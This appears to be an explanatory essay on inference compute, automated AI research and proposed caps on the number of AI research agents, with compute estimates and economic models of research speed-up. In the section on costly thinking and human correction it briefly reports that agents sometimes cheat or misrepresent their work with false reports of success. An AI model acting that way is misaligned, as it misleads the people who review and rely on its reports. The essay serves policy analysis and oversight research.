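# Inference compute, automated AI research and the case for inference caps

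## Training, inference and the automation of AI research

An inference cap is a proposed limit on how much AI a developer may use for AI research. The limit could apply to computing power, the number of models running at once, or how capable those models are. The proposal depends on the difference between using computer chips to train a model and using them to run it.

### Making a model and running it

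A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a fixed procedure for multiplying and adding them. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Training sets the weights. The developer starts with random numbers, has the model predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, and after each batch adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Inference is running the model after training. Someone supplies a text, and the model continues it one token at a time without changing its weights.

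Engineers measure computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Producing one token takes about two FLOP per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Learning from one token takes about six, because calculating how to adjust the weights takes roughly twice as much computation as making the prediction. A hypothetical model with 100 billion weights would therefore need about 200 billion FLOP per output token, and training it on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same amount of computation, used for inference, would produce about 30 trillion tokens. Real models depart from this estimate in both directions, because many use only part of their weights for any one token, and chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training. But a developer with enough chips to train a large model in a few months can also use them to run it on a very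 large scale.

Running a trained model on a large scale means running many copies of it, each an instance working on its own stream of tasks. The weights are a file that a developer can load onto thousands of machines. Inference does not change the file, so the copies do not interfere with one another. A copy does not need its own chip, because a single machine can handle many streams of text together. The chips fetch a weight from memory once and apply it to dozens of conversations in the same pass. Training a second human expert costs about as much as training the first, but a second copy of a model needs no further training, so it costs only its inference.

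According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion, in 2026 by running around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours. They generated 130 billion tokens, which is about 13 million tokens per agent, or 41 a second.

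### Three uses of compute in a laboratory

AI research also uses chips for experiments. For example, a researcher may suspect that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. An AI agent, which is a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor, writes the scripts to test this, which uses inference compute. The scripts then train two small models, one on each mix, and compare the results. This counts as experiment compute, even though it involves training. If the new mix works better, the developer uses it in the next full-sized run, which counts as training compute.

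Outsiders do not know how the big developers divide their chips among these uses. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) want governments to consider making companies report how they split research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems that do research. Their co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so the request comes partly from within the industry.

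The split can also change within days. In August 2026 OpenAI confined work on its Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the following week the number of processors assigned to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by a further 59.2%, and about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models.

Reinforcement learning, the kind of training in that example, also blurs the line between training and inference. Suppose a model is being trained on a programming exercise with an automatic test. It writes 64 solutions of 10,000 tokens each, eight pass the test, and the training software adjusts the weights to make text like those eight more likely. Writing the 640,000 tokens is technically the same operation as answering a customer, so it counts as inference, but its only purpose is to train the model. Chan and colleagues describe this method as a way around the shortage of human-written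 text in mathematics and coding.

If a rule about inference exempts these attempts, a developer can classify a great deal of computation as training, but if it includes them, it also restricts training. The attempts are internal inference, which a developer runs for its own purposes and which also includes coding agents and evaluations, while external inference serves customers.

### The feedback loop

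New software can be used as soon as it is ready, while new chips take years because factories and data centres have to be built first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts from this difference. It defines software as everything except the hardware: model architectures, training methods, data, and the programs that let a model use tools. The paper asks what would happen if AI systems took over all software research while the stock of chips stayed fixed. It calls such systems ASARA, short for AI Systems for AI R&D Automation, and uses "software intelligence explosion" to mean that progress on those fixed chips keeps getting faster.

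The loop has four steps.

1. A developer builds a model that can do the work of its researchers.
2. It runs the model in many copies on the chips it already has. Eth and Davidson expect the copies to outnumber today's leading human researchers by orders of magnitude soon after such a model exists.
3. The copies find better software. Some improvements are gains in efficiency, so that the same work takes fewer FLOP and the same chips hold more copies. Others are gains in capability, so that each copy does better work.
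4. The developer puts the improved model straight back into research, and the loop returns to step 2 with a larger or abler workforce.

Step 3 can be illustrated with Forethought's estimate that the efficiency of running language models doubles about every six months. At that rate, a developer that can run 30,000 copies could run 60,000 after six months and 480,000 after two years without buying more chips, even excluding the contribution of the extra copies. Chan and colleagues write that the current pace of efficiency gains would enlarge a fully automated workforce a hundredfold "over months or years". With a doubling every six months, a hundredfold increase would take a bit over three years. Their faster cases rely on price declines that partly reflect cheaper hardware.

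Chan and colleagues list several frictions that could keep the loop from speeding up: easy discoveries run out, experiments need compute, training needs data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a full training run can take three months or more however clever the researchers are. They call the evidence preliminary and in places mixed, but think on balance that the loop could overcome these frictions.

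An inference cap would act on step 2, whereas AI policy usually acts elsewhere. Forethought points out that most governance proposals work through hardware, for instance by tracking chips or requiring safety evaluations for models trained above a certain amount of computation, and that fast software progress would soon make such hardware-based measures obsolete for the leading developers.

### How far automation has gone

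No leading developer claims to have achieved recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic said that it had not reached that point, but that its Claude models were doing much more of the work. Claude's share of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase rose from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

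The newer figure, from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, is above 90% for September 2026. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), an article on the Argentine news site Infobae, lists the gaps in it. Anthropic does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, a change or a bundle of changes, and does not say how much of the code goes into use without human edits. Anthropic concedes that nobody outside the company has verified several of its operating metrics. It also sells a coding agent, so the figure helps advertise its product. Even a perfectly measured share of code would be a poor guide to the share of research, because a person can spend a week deciding what to try and an agent can then write the code in an afternoon.

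A second Anthropic figure is more relevant. The company reported that in August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic rates tasks on six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and "AI leads" is the second highest. At that level, agents complete most of a task end to end from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct the course and approve the result. One level lower, at "AI collaborates", agents do large chunks of the task under close direction, and people make the decisions and combine the pieces. Over 90% of the work is at that level or higher. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured.

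Anthropic also said that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August. It had 5,300 employees at the end of September, so that is nearly six agents per employee. But Pistillo and colleagues also quote Anthropic as saying that Claude sessions are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for a person to respond. If the 30,000 includes waiting sessions, only about 6,000 agents would be working at any one time, or about one per employee.

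OpenAI's figures for the same month are similar. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 6 September 2026) reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. That is about 25 hours of running time, or about one agent working round the clock for each researcher. Until June, total agent running time at OpenAI had been below total human labour. The match with Anthropic may well be a coincidence, since the two companies count different things over different groups of staff.

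In the same publication, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. The word "intern" is fair, because a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal part of what the agents wrote, and people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary, and it used an AI classifier to judge whether the tasks had succeeded.

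Ten weeks later OpenAI published a sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial…* (2026) reports the sequel's main numbers. The estimated rate at which agents completed tasks on their own changed between March and October as follows.

| Length of the task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
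| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warns that part of the gain may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. Success rates also varied widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write code for inference systems. In October, a typical researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices outside customers pay, up from a median of just over $600 in mid-August.

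Reports of the sequel's figure for agent use differ. Pistillo and colleagues give it as 5.7 agent-workdays per human workday, while Infobae gives it as 5.7 per researcher per calendar day, which would be about eight per working day. Until it is clear which is correct, comparing 5.7 with September's 3.1 won't give a reliable growth rate.

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers responsible for pre-training (the long first phase, on general text) credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights. Another said that the main idea was their own but worked well only after a change Codex had suggested. Researchers working on later phases of training still credited people with every idea they named. Agents therefore do much of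 the work but so far have little role in directing it, which is less than the loop requires in its pure form. They already do enough that the number of agents running affects how much research gets done.

Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in *When AI Builds AI* that the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. The main outside check is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

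Delays in measurement are a further problem. Anthropic told investors in an updated prospectus that, based on its forecasts for future systems, it may soon cross its own threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress" due to AI. According to Infobae's *Claude ya programa más del 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), it added that its data arrive with a delay, so it might detect an acceleration only after it has happened. A government that waited for clear measurements before imposing any limits would learn of it even later.

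### From a slower pace to a cap

Some of the calls to slow the process come from the companies driving it. In June 2026, Anthropic asked for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause frontier development, because a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A July 2026 letter makes the demand in its title, "Pacing the Frontier", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the phrase for his own essay in September.

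However, inspectors cannot measure a pace directly. The phrase does not specify whether model capability, training compute, or the number of agents working on successor models should grow more slowly, or how fast is too fast.

Chan and colleagues ask policymakers to develop ways to "pace and constrain scale-ups of automated AI R&D". Their options include limits on how much capabilities may rise within a given period and the power to pause particular research workloads in data centres, but they give no units or thresholds. They also warn that a government could abuse a badly designed mechanism to slow every company except a favoured one.

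An inference cap fills the gap by limiting the automated workforce. The case for it depends on many premises and can fail at any of them. For instance, the first three premises below could all be true, and a cap would still achieve nothing if a developer could disguise its research agents as customers.

1. Copies of AI models can do AI research, and the chips that developers already own can run enough copies to dwarf their human staff.
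2. More copies would make AI progress substantially faster, even if the compute for experiments did not grow in step.
3. Limits on training compute leave this workforce untouched.
4. There is something definite to limit, whether inference compute, the number of copies or the capability of the models, and limiting it would hold back automated research.
5. Developers and inspectors can tell inference for research from inference for customers.
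6. Rival companies and rival states can check that the others comply.
7. The cap can survive commercial demand for inference, which gives developers a reason to keep adding chips.
8. Too little research capacity lies outside the cap's reach, in open-weight models, stolen models and unregistered hardware, to undo its effect.
9. The time that the cap buys is worth what it costs.

If all nine hold, governments or developers should limit the inference that goes into AI research.

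## How many AI researchers a stock of chips can run

The case for a cap starts from the claim that chips already in place could run an automated workforce far larger than any developer's human staff. A rough count of copies takes one division, of the computation that the chips deliver each second by the computation that one copy uses each second:

copies = (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation) ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per copy)

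Parameters are the model's weights, and active parameters are the ones it uses to process a given token. The formula includes a factor of 2 because each active parameter requires two FLOP per token. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has AI chips with the computing power of a million Nvidia H100s, or a million H100-equivalents. All the values below are assumptions, rounded for easy arithmetic.

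| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Chips | 1 million H100-equivalents |
| Peak speed of each chip | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second |
| Utilisation | 20% |
| Active parameters | 200 billion |
| Speed of each copy | 50 tokens per second |

The chips deliver 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.2 = 2 × 10²⁰ useful FLOP per second. Each copy uses 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 50 = 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, so the chips can run 10 million copies, or ten per chip. Together the copies generate 500 million tokens a second, or about 43 trillion a day.

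The inputs are realistic for a large developer. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published in October 2025 by the research institute Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in total. It put utilisation at 5% to 30% and the active parameters of GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, at 50 to 300 billion. Stocks have grown a lot since. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

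Changing any input changes the number of copies proportionally. If utilisation is 5% instead of 20%, the same chips run 2.5 million copies, and at 30% they run 15 million. Combining the unfavourable ends of Epoch AI's ranges for utilisation and model size gives about 1.7 million copies, and the favourable ends give 60 million.

The example also assumes that every chip runs inference, which no developer does in normal times. Epoch AI estimated that about 44% of OpenAI's stock ran models, mostly for customers, while the rest did training and experiments. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* says developers can often get the same performance by spending ten times more on training and about ten times less on inference, or the reverse. With that trade-off, total cost is lowest when the two budgets are about equal, so a roughly even split makes economic sense.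 A developer could therefore run the 10 million copies only if it stopped everything else, including serving customers.

### Memory, batches and long contexts

The formula counts arithmetic, but chips that generate text often spend their time waiting for data. To produce one token, they must move the model's weights from memory to the processors. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates how long this takes for Kimi K2.6, a model whose weights anyone can download, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so one full read takes about 0.9 milliseconds. A rack serving a single user would have to repeat that read for every token, so it could produce at most about 1,150 tokens a second, and its processors would be idle most of the time.

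Batching solves much of this problem, because one read of the weights can serve every user in the batch. For requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the rack's total output rises until about 870 users share it. At that point the processors are fully busy and the rack produces about 670,000 tokens a second, nearly 600 times as much as for one user. Real racks produce fewer tokens. Epoch AI fitted the calculation to 111 test runs and found that chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed, so it cut its estimate for the rack to about 400,000 tokens a second.

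Chips produce fewer tokens per second when contexts are long. The context is all the text the model has in view, which for a coding agent can include many files and the record of everything the agent has tried. The chips store intermediate results for each token of context and read them again for every new token. Users in a batch share the model's weights, but each has a separate context, so the chips must read these results separately for each user. Epoch AI estimated how many output tokens all the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 3.4 million at the end of 2025, could produce with Kimi K2.6. The total was 20 billion a second with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input, and 500 million with 128,000.

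That is a fortyfold fall from the shortest context to the longest. If the same loss applied to the worked example, 10 million copies would become 250,000.

The figure of forty probably overstates the loss for agents. Epoch AI's calculation assumes that the chips process the whole input for each request, but each step an agent takes usually repeats nearly all the text of the previous one. An operator can store the intermediate results for that text instead of computing them again, and the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis describe this reuse as extremely high in agent workloads. But the stored results fill the chips' fast memory, so the operator has to move some of them to slower memory and back. How much of the loss an operator recovers depends on its hardware and software.

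### From copies to researchers

A copy that writes 50 tokens a second can work 24 hours a day instead of a researcher's eight, which triples its output. It also produces text six times faster than a person thinks, if human thought runs at about 380 words a minute, or 8 tokens a second, as Epoch AI assumed. On those two factors alone, each copy is equivalent to 18 people, and the 10 million copies are equivalent to 180 million.

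That number is far too generous, because it rests on the assumption that a token of model output is worth as much as a token of human thought. A better method is to give an agent a task that takes a person a known time and count the tokens it uses. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for an hour of human work, or 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. Chan and colleagues use 500,000 tokens a day, the average that models produced in runs of up to eight hours on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The estimated size of the workforce varies more than thirtyfold depending on how many tokens are counted as a day of human work.

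| Tokens per researcher-day | Where the figure comes from | Researchers supported by 43 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 | Human thinking speed | 180 million |
| 500,000 | Research tasks of up to eight hours | 86 million |
| 800,000 | GPT-5 on software tasks, low end | 54 million |
| 8 million | GPT-5 on software tasks, high end | 5.4 million |

The two most detailed published estimates use this method. Epoch AI estimated the supply of tokens both from OpenAI's inference chips, which could have produced 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day, and from its traffic, which Epoch AI put at about 20 trillion (about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at an assumed 4,000 tokens each, plus outside developers' use). The combined estimate had a median of 19 trillion. Epoch AI divided this supply by a mixture of the human-thought and software-task rates to get 7 million "digital workers", with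 a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Chan and colleagues also estimate for OpenAI, dividing a supply of 10 trillion tokens a day by 500,000 tokens a day per researcher. That gives 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. In their main text, they use the bottom of the range, "at least millions of top human researchers", and compare it with the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ. The two estimates agree, but this is weak support for either because Chan and colleagues say that they follow Epoch AI's method.

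Their figure of 500,000 is also hard to defend as an estimate of how much a model must write to do a top researcher's day of work. It measures how much the models wrote when given day-long tasks, whether or not they did as well as a person would have. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, reported that the best systems matched experts on the same benchmark only up to a time limit of about four hours. Newer models are better, but they may also write more.

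How people use agents at work suggests that an automated researcher would cost more. Epoch AI cites reports that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on AI, enough for about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 and the accompanying input. Apple still employs the engineers, so those tokens assist a day of human work rather than replace it. The typical OpenAI researcher's $2,400 a day in October 2026 would buy about 40 million output tokens at the same price. If each automated researcher needed that many a day, the chips in the worked example would support about a million researchers.

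Forethought takes a different route and starts from training. Its 2025 paper argues that the chips that trained a leading model could afterwards run "probably hundreds of thousands of copies" of it, each producing about ten words a second. A short calculation shows where such a number can come from. Training takes six FLOP per weight for each token and inference takes two, so the size of the model cancels out:

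copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (length of training in seconds × tokens per second per copy)

A cluster that trains a model on 10 trillion tokens in 90 days can run roughly 300,000 copies of that model, each producing 13 tokens (about ten words) a second, if utilisation is the same in training and inference. A cluster that trains a model on ten times as many tokens in the same 90 days can run ten times as many copies. Forethought expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years.

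An older approach divides the available computation by that of a human brain, often put at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. For OpenAI's inference chips in 2025, this gives only about 100,000 workers. But the brain figure is a guess, and an AI model may not need as much computation as a brain to do the same task. Counting tokens is therefore the better method, even though its estimates vary enormously.

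All these totals treat researchers as interchangeable. MacAskill and Moorhouse recall a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player, beat tens of thousands of people who voted on each move, with four world-class players suggesting options. If a field depends on a few exceptional people, millions of copies at the level of a competent engineer will contribute much less than the headcount implies. Even equally able copies may add less and less as their number grows, because someone has to divide up their work and recombine it, as Phil Trammell argues in a report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

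### More copies, faster copies or longer thinking

A developer can use the same inference compute to run many copies of a model, run fewer copies at higher speed, or let each copy write more tokens before it answers. The table shows ways to divide the 500 million tokens a second from the worked example, for tasks that would each take a researcher a day and an agent 500,000 tokens.

| Use of the compute | Copies | Tokens per second per copy | Tokens per task | Time per task | Tasks finished per day |
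|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More copies | 10 million | 50 | 500,000 | 2.8 hours | 86 million |
| Faster copies | 1 million | 500 | 500,000 | 17 minutes | 86 million |
| Longer thinking | 10 million | 50 | 5 million | 28 hours | 8.6 million |

Running many copies suits work that splits into independent parts, such as trying a thousand variants of a training method, while running copies faster is more useful when each step depends on the result of the last. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies at the end of 2027. Each copy would think at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second. Together they would produce about 670 million tokens a second, slightly more than the total in the worked example.

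The table does not account for the processor time wasted when a developer puts fewer users in each batch to get faster responses. Epoch AI's fitted calculation also includes a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step, which limits a copy to 200 steps a second. Operators can partly overcome this limit with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that this makes a copy about three times as fast, so it could reach perhaps 600 tokens a second. The 500 words a second in the AI 2027 forecast are about 670 tokens, so reaching that speed would require somewhat better hardware or a model that runs with less delay.

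Longer thinking reduces the number of tasks a stock of chips can finish, but it can let a model solve problems it would otherwise fail. How much it helps depends on how easy the answers are to check. Epoch AI reproduces estimates from a 2023 review by Villalobos and Atkinson for models that make many attempts at a problem and keep the best one. When checking is easy, as with code that has automatic tests, up to a million times more inference can substitute for up to a thousand times more training compute. When checking is hard, the gains stop after about 28 times more inference, which is worth about ten times more training compute. Much of AI research is code with tests, but it is hard to check which idea deserves a large training run.

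### Growth on unchanged chips

The workforce can also grow without more chips. Suppose researchers match the performance of the 200-billion-parameter model with one that has 20 billion active parameters. Each copy then needs a tenth of the arithmetic, so by the formula the same million chips run 100 million copies instead of 10 million. A limit on chip purchases would not affect this growth.

A tenfold gain takes about 20 months at Forethought's rate of one doubling every six months, while MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate one year. They also expect inference compute to grow 2.5 times a year, so their "AI population" grows 25-fold annually. They imagine a starting workforce of 100,000 expert-level AI researchers. At their tenfold rate, it would match the world's roughly 10 million human researchers after two years on the same chips, or after about 17 months if inference compute also grew at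 their rate.

The tenfold rate is shaky because it rests mainly on prices, which also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept thinner margins. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. Chan and colleagues cite price declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, which makes the average hard to interpret.

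In a second argument, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effective training compute, meaning raw computation multiplied by gains in algorithms, grows more than tenfold a year. They assume that each doubling halves the compute needed to run a model at a given level of capability. But in a footnote they derive a less favourable relationship, in which that halving takes four times as much effective training compute. On that basis, a tenfold rise cuts the compute needed per copy only about threefold, and the population grows about eightfold a year instead of 25-fold. The argument is weaker still for a fixed stock of chips, because most of the growth in effective training compute comes from bigger training runs, while better algorithms contribute about threefold a year.

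Developers also don't have to use efficiency gains to run more copies. Forethought notes that they usually prefer a more capable model at the same running cost to the old model at a lower cost. The more capable model can be better for research, as the chess game suggests, but this preference makes a headcount at fixed ability a poor forecast of how many copies will run.

The capacity to run agents has been growing faster than the chips' arithmetic speed. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that agentic inference capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. If a regulator had started that year with a correct figure for agentic capacity and updated it only by the growth in H100-equivalents, its figure would have been 43% too low by the end.

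### Costly thinking and human correction

One objection to all these totals is that today's agents need a lot of computation and human help to do what an expert does. Forethought says the first systems able to automate AI research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, in which case 10 million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people.

At ten words a second, Forethought's bad case would mean about 140 million tokens for an hour of expert work. GPT-5 needed at most about 1 million on METR's one-hour tasks, and Epoch AI put the cost at $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer. So on tasks that agents can already do, they use far fewer tokens than in the bad case. But the bad case is about tasks at the edge of their ability, where nobody has a comparable measurement.

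Even at 140 million tokens per hour of expert work, the 43 trillion tokens a day in the worked example would do the work of about 38,000 experts, several times the research staff of any leading company. If long contexts also reduced this number by the full factor of forty, it would fall below 1,000, and the automated workforce would be smaller than the human one. Forethought replies that efficiency gains would soon reduce the compute required. But if efficiency doubles every six months, a hundredfold reduction takes more than three years, and a workforce that small could do little to speed this up. The claim that existing chips could run a workforce much larger than the human staff therefore holds under either pessimistic assumption alone, but not under both.

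Failed attempts matter less, as long as software can detect them. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of tasks of four to eight hours on their own in October. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a developer would need about three attempts per success, which would shrink its effective workforce to about a third. But some tasks fail every time, and running more copies doesn't help with those. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. They also note that agents sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work, and people have to spend time uncovering false reports of success.

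Human correction limits the workforce, but the formula does not include it. Suppose a company has 3,000 researchers who only check agents' work, and each day-long task needs half an hour of their attention. Each researcher can check 16 tasks in an eight-hour day, so the company can use 48,000 researcher-days of automated work per day, whether its chips could run 100,000 copies or 10 million. That is still 16 times the human staff, and far more than the roughly six agents per employee that Anthropic reported in August. To reach the millions in the published estimates, the company would have to leave nearly all of the work unchecked by people.

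## Whether more copies mean faster progress

Millions of automated researchers would add little if most of them had to wait for chips to test their ideas. The gain from more copies therefore depends on how far extra thinking can make up for experiments the developer cannot run.

### Labour and experiment compute

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that converts amounts of inputs into an amount of output. Much of the debate about automated AI research uses one with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

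Y = [a·C^ρ + (1−a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, C is experiment compute, and L is research labour by people or copies. Each equals 1 at today's level, so Y = 6 means progress at six times today's pace. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of compute. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily one input replaces the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1−ρ).

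When ρ is above zero, labour and compute are substitutes. A team that is short of chips can nearly keep up by thinking harder, for instance by running its experiments on smaller models and stopping the hopeless ones early. When ρ is below zero, the two are complements. A bakery with one oven, for example, gains from a second baker but hardly at all from a hundredth. Adding labour alone can then raise the pace only up to a limit, which is 32 times today's pace when a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2.

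Suppose automation raises research labour 100-fold while experiment compute stays the same, and a = 0.5. If ρ = −0.2, then 100^(−0.2) is about 0.40, the average of 0.40 and 1 is 0.70, and 0.70^(−5) is about 6. The table also shows what happens if a regulator then cuts either the copies or the experiment compute by 90%. Copies supply nearly all the labour, so cutting them by 90% leaves about ten times today's labour.

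| Situation | Pace if ρ = −0.2 (complements) | Pace if ρ = +0.6 (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Labour up 100-fold, no cap | 6.0 | 35 |
| Copies cut by 90% | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| Experiment compute cut by 90% | 1.04 | 32 |

If labour can replace experiments (ρ = +0.6), a cap on copies cuts the pace of progress by 87%, while a cap on experiment compute cuts it by only 7%. If labour cannot replace experiments (ρ = −0.2), a cap on copies cuts the pace by 54% and a cap on experiment compute cuts it by 83%. Capping copies is less risky for a regulator who does not know ρ, because it more than halves the pace in both cases.

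However, the result for complements depends on how much labour the developer starts with. If labour had grown 10,000-fold, cutting copies by 90% would only reduce the pace from 15 to 10 times today's, because most of those copies were adding very little. To slow research much, a cap would have to be far below the number of copies the chips can run.

The developer can also move the idle chips to experiments. If experiments and copies each had half of the developer's research chips before the cap, this raises experiment compute by 90%, and the pace recovers from 2.8 to 4.1 when ρ = −0.2, or from 4.6 to 5.3 when ρ = +0.6. A cap on copies alone therefore slows progress less than the table suggests.

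### What past budgets imply about ρ

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from the budgets of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and a company that can easily replace staff with compute will respond by buying a lot more compute per employee. The paper infers σ from the size of that response. If the relative price of compute halves and compute per employee doubles, σ is 1. If compute per employee instead rises sixfold, σ is about 2.6.

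They found roughly the sixfold response. Their estimate of 2.58 (standard error 0.34) corresponds to ρ = +0.61, the right-hand column of the table.

But raw compute may be the wrong measure. A technique that helps a small model can fail in a large one, so researchers may need experiments close to the size of the latest models, and these require more compute as the models grow. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could run, which they assumed was proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The formula does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour contributes nothing unless the number of near-frontier experiments also grows, so a cap would not slow research at a developer with copies to spare.

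Neither number is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Their headcounts include operations and product staff, and many of their wage figures come from job postings and salary websites.

The fixed ratio is most harmful in the second version. It implies that every company could always run the same number of near-frontier experiments, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of their regression, so the result mostly reflects how headcounts changed. The first version has better data, but adding training compute to the regression reduced its estimate from 2.58 to roughly zero. The estimate should have stayed about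 the same if raw compute were the right measure.

### The case against a compute bottleneck

Sceptics of very fast software progress often use estimates of ρ from other industries. Epoch AI cited an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which would limit AI progress to about six times today's pace. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that such estimates exaggerate the bottleneck. He puts the range of estimates in economics at −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit progress to between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. He thinks ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

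Some of Davidson's reasons concern the economic data. In the situations economists have studied, the ratio of labour to capital often varied by only about a factor of two, while automation would raise it by several orders of magnitude. Studies of longer periods also find higher values of ρ, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around whichever input has become plentiful. In Davidson's view, fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks.

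Economists also measured the effect of more workers rather than better ones. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would go six times faster if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are about right, a developer under a cap on copies could recover much of the lost speed by making each copy more capable.

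Another argument is that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. One objection is that the experiments that matter grow along with frontier models. Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

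This is decent evidence against a strict bottleneck, but total compute grew rapidly throughout the decade. Chan and colleagues point out that some software gains depend on scale. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, helps much more when training compute is high than when it is low. Past progress may therefore overstate what researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

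Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves. He doubts that an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, given everything they could optimise, and he finds even a 30-fold limit somewhat low. This judgement strongly influences his estimate of ρ and rests on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers. He concedes that a sceptic could simply accept a low ceiling.

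He gives a fairly cautious estimate of a 10% to 40% chance that software progress could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year on existing hardware. He also says that the difference between ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 matters little in the early stages, but the formula doesn't really support that. With a = 0.5, a thousandfold increase in labour gives about 10 times today's pace at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times at ρ = 0.

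### Innovations that needed few chips

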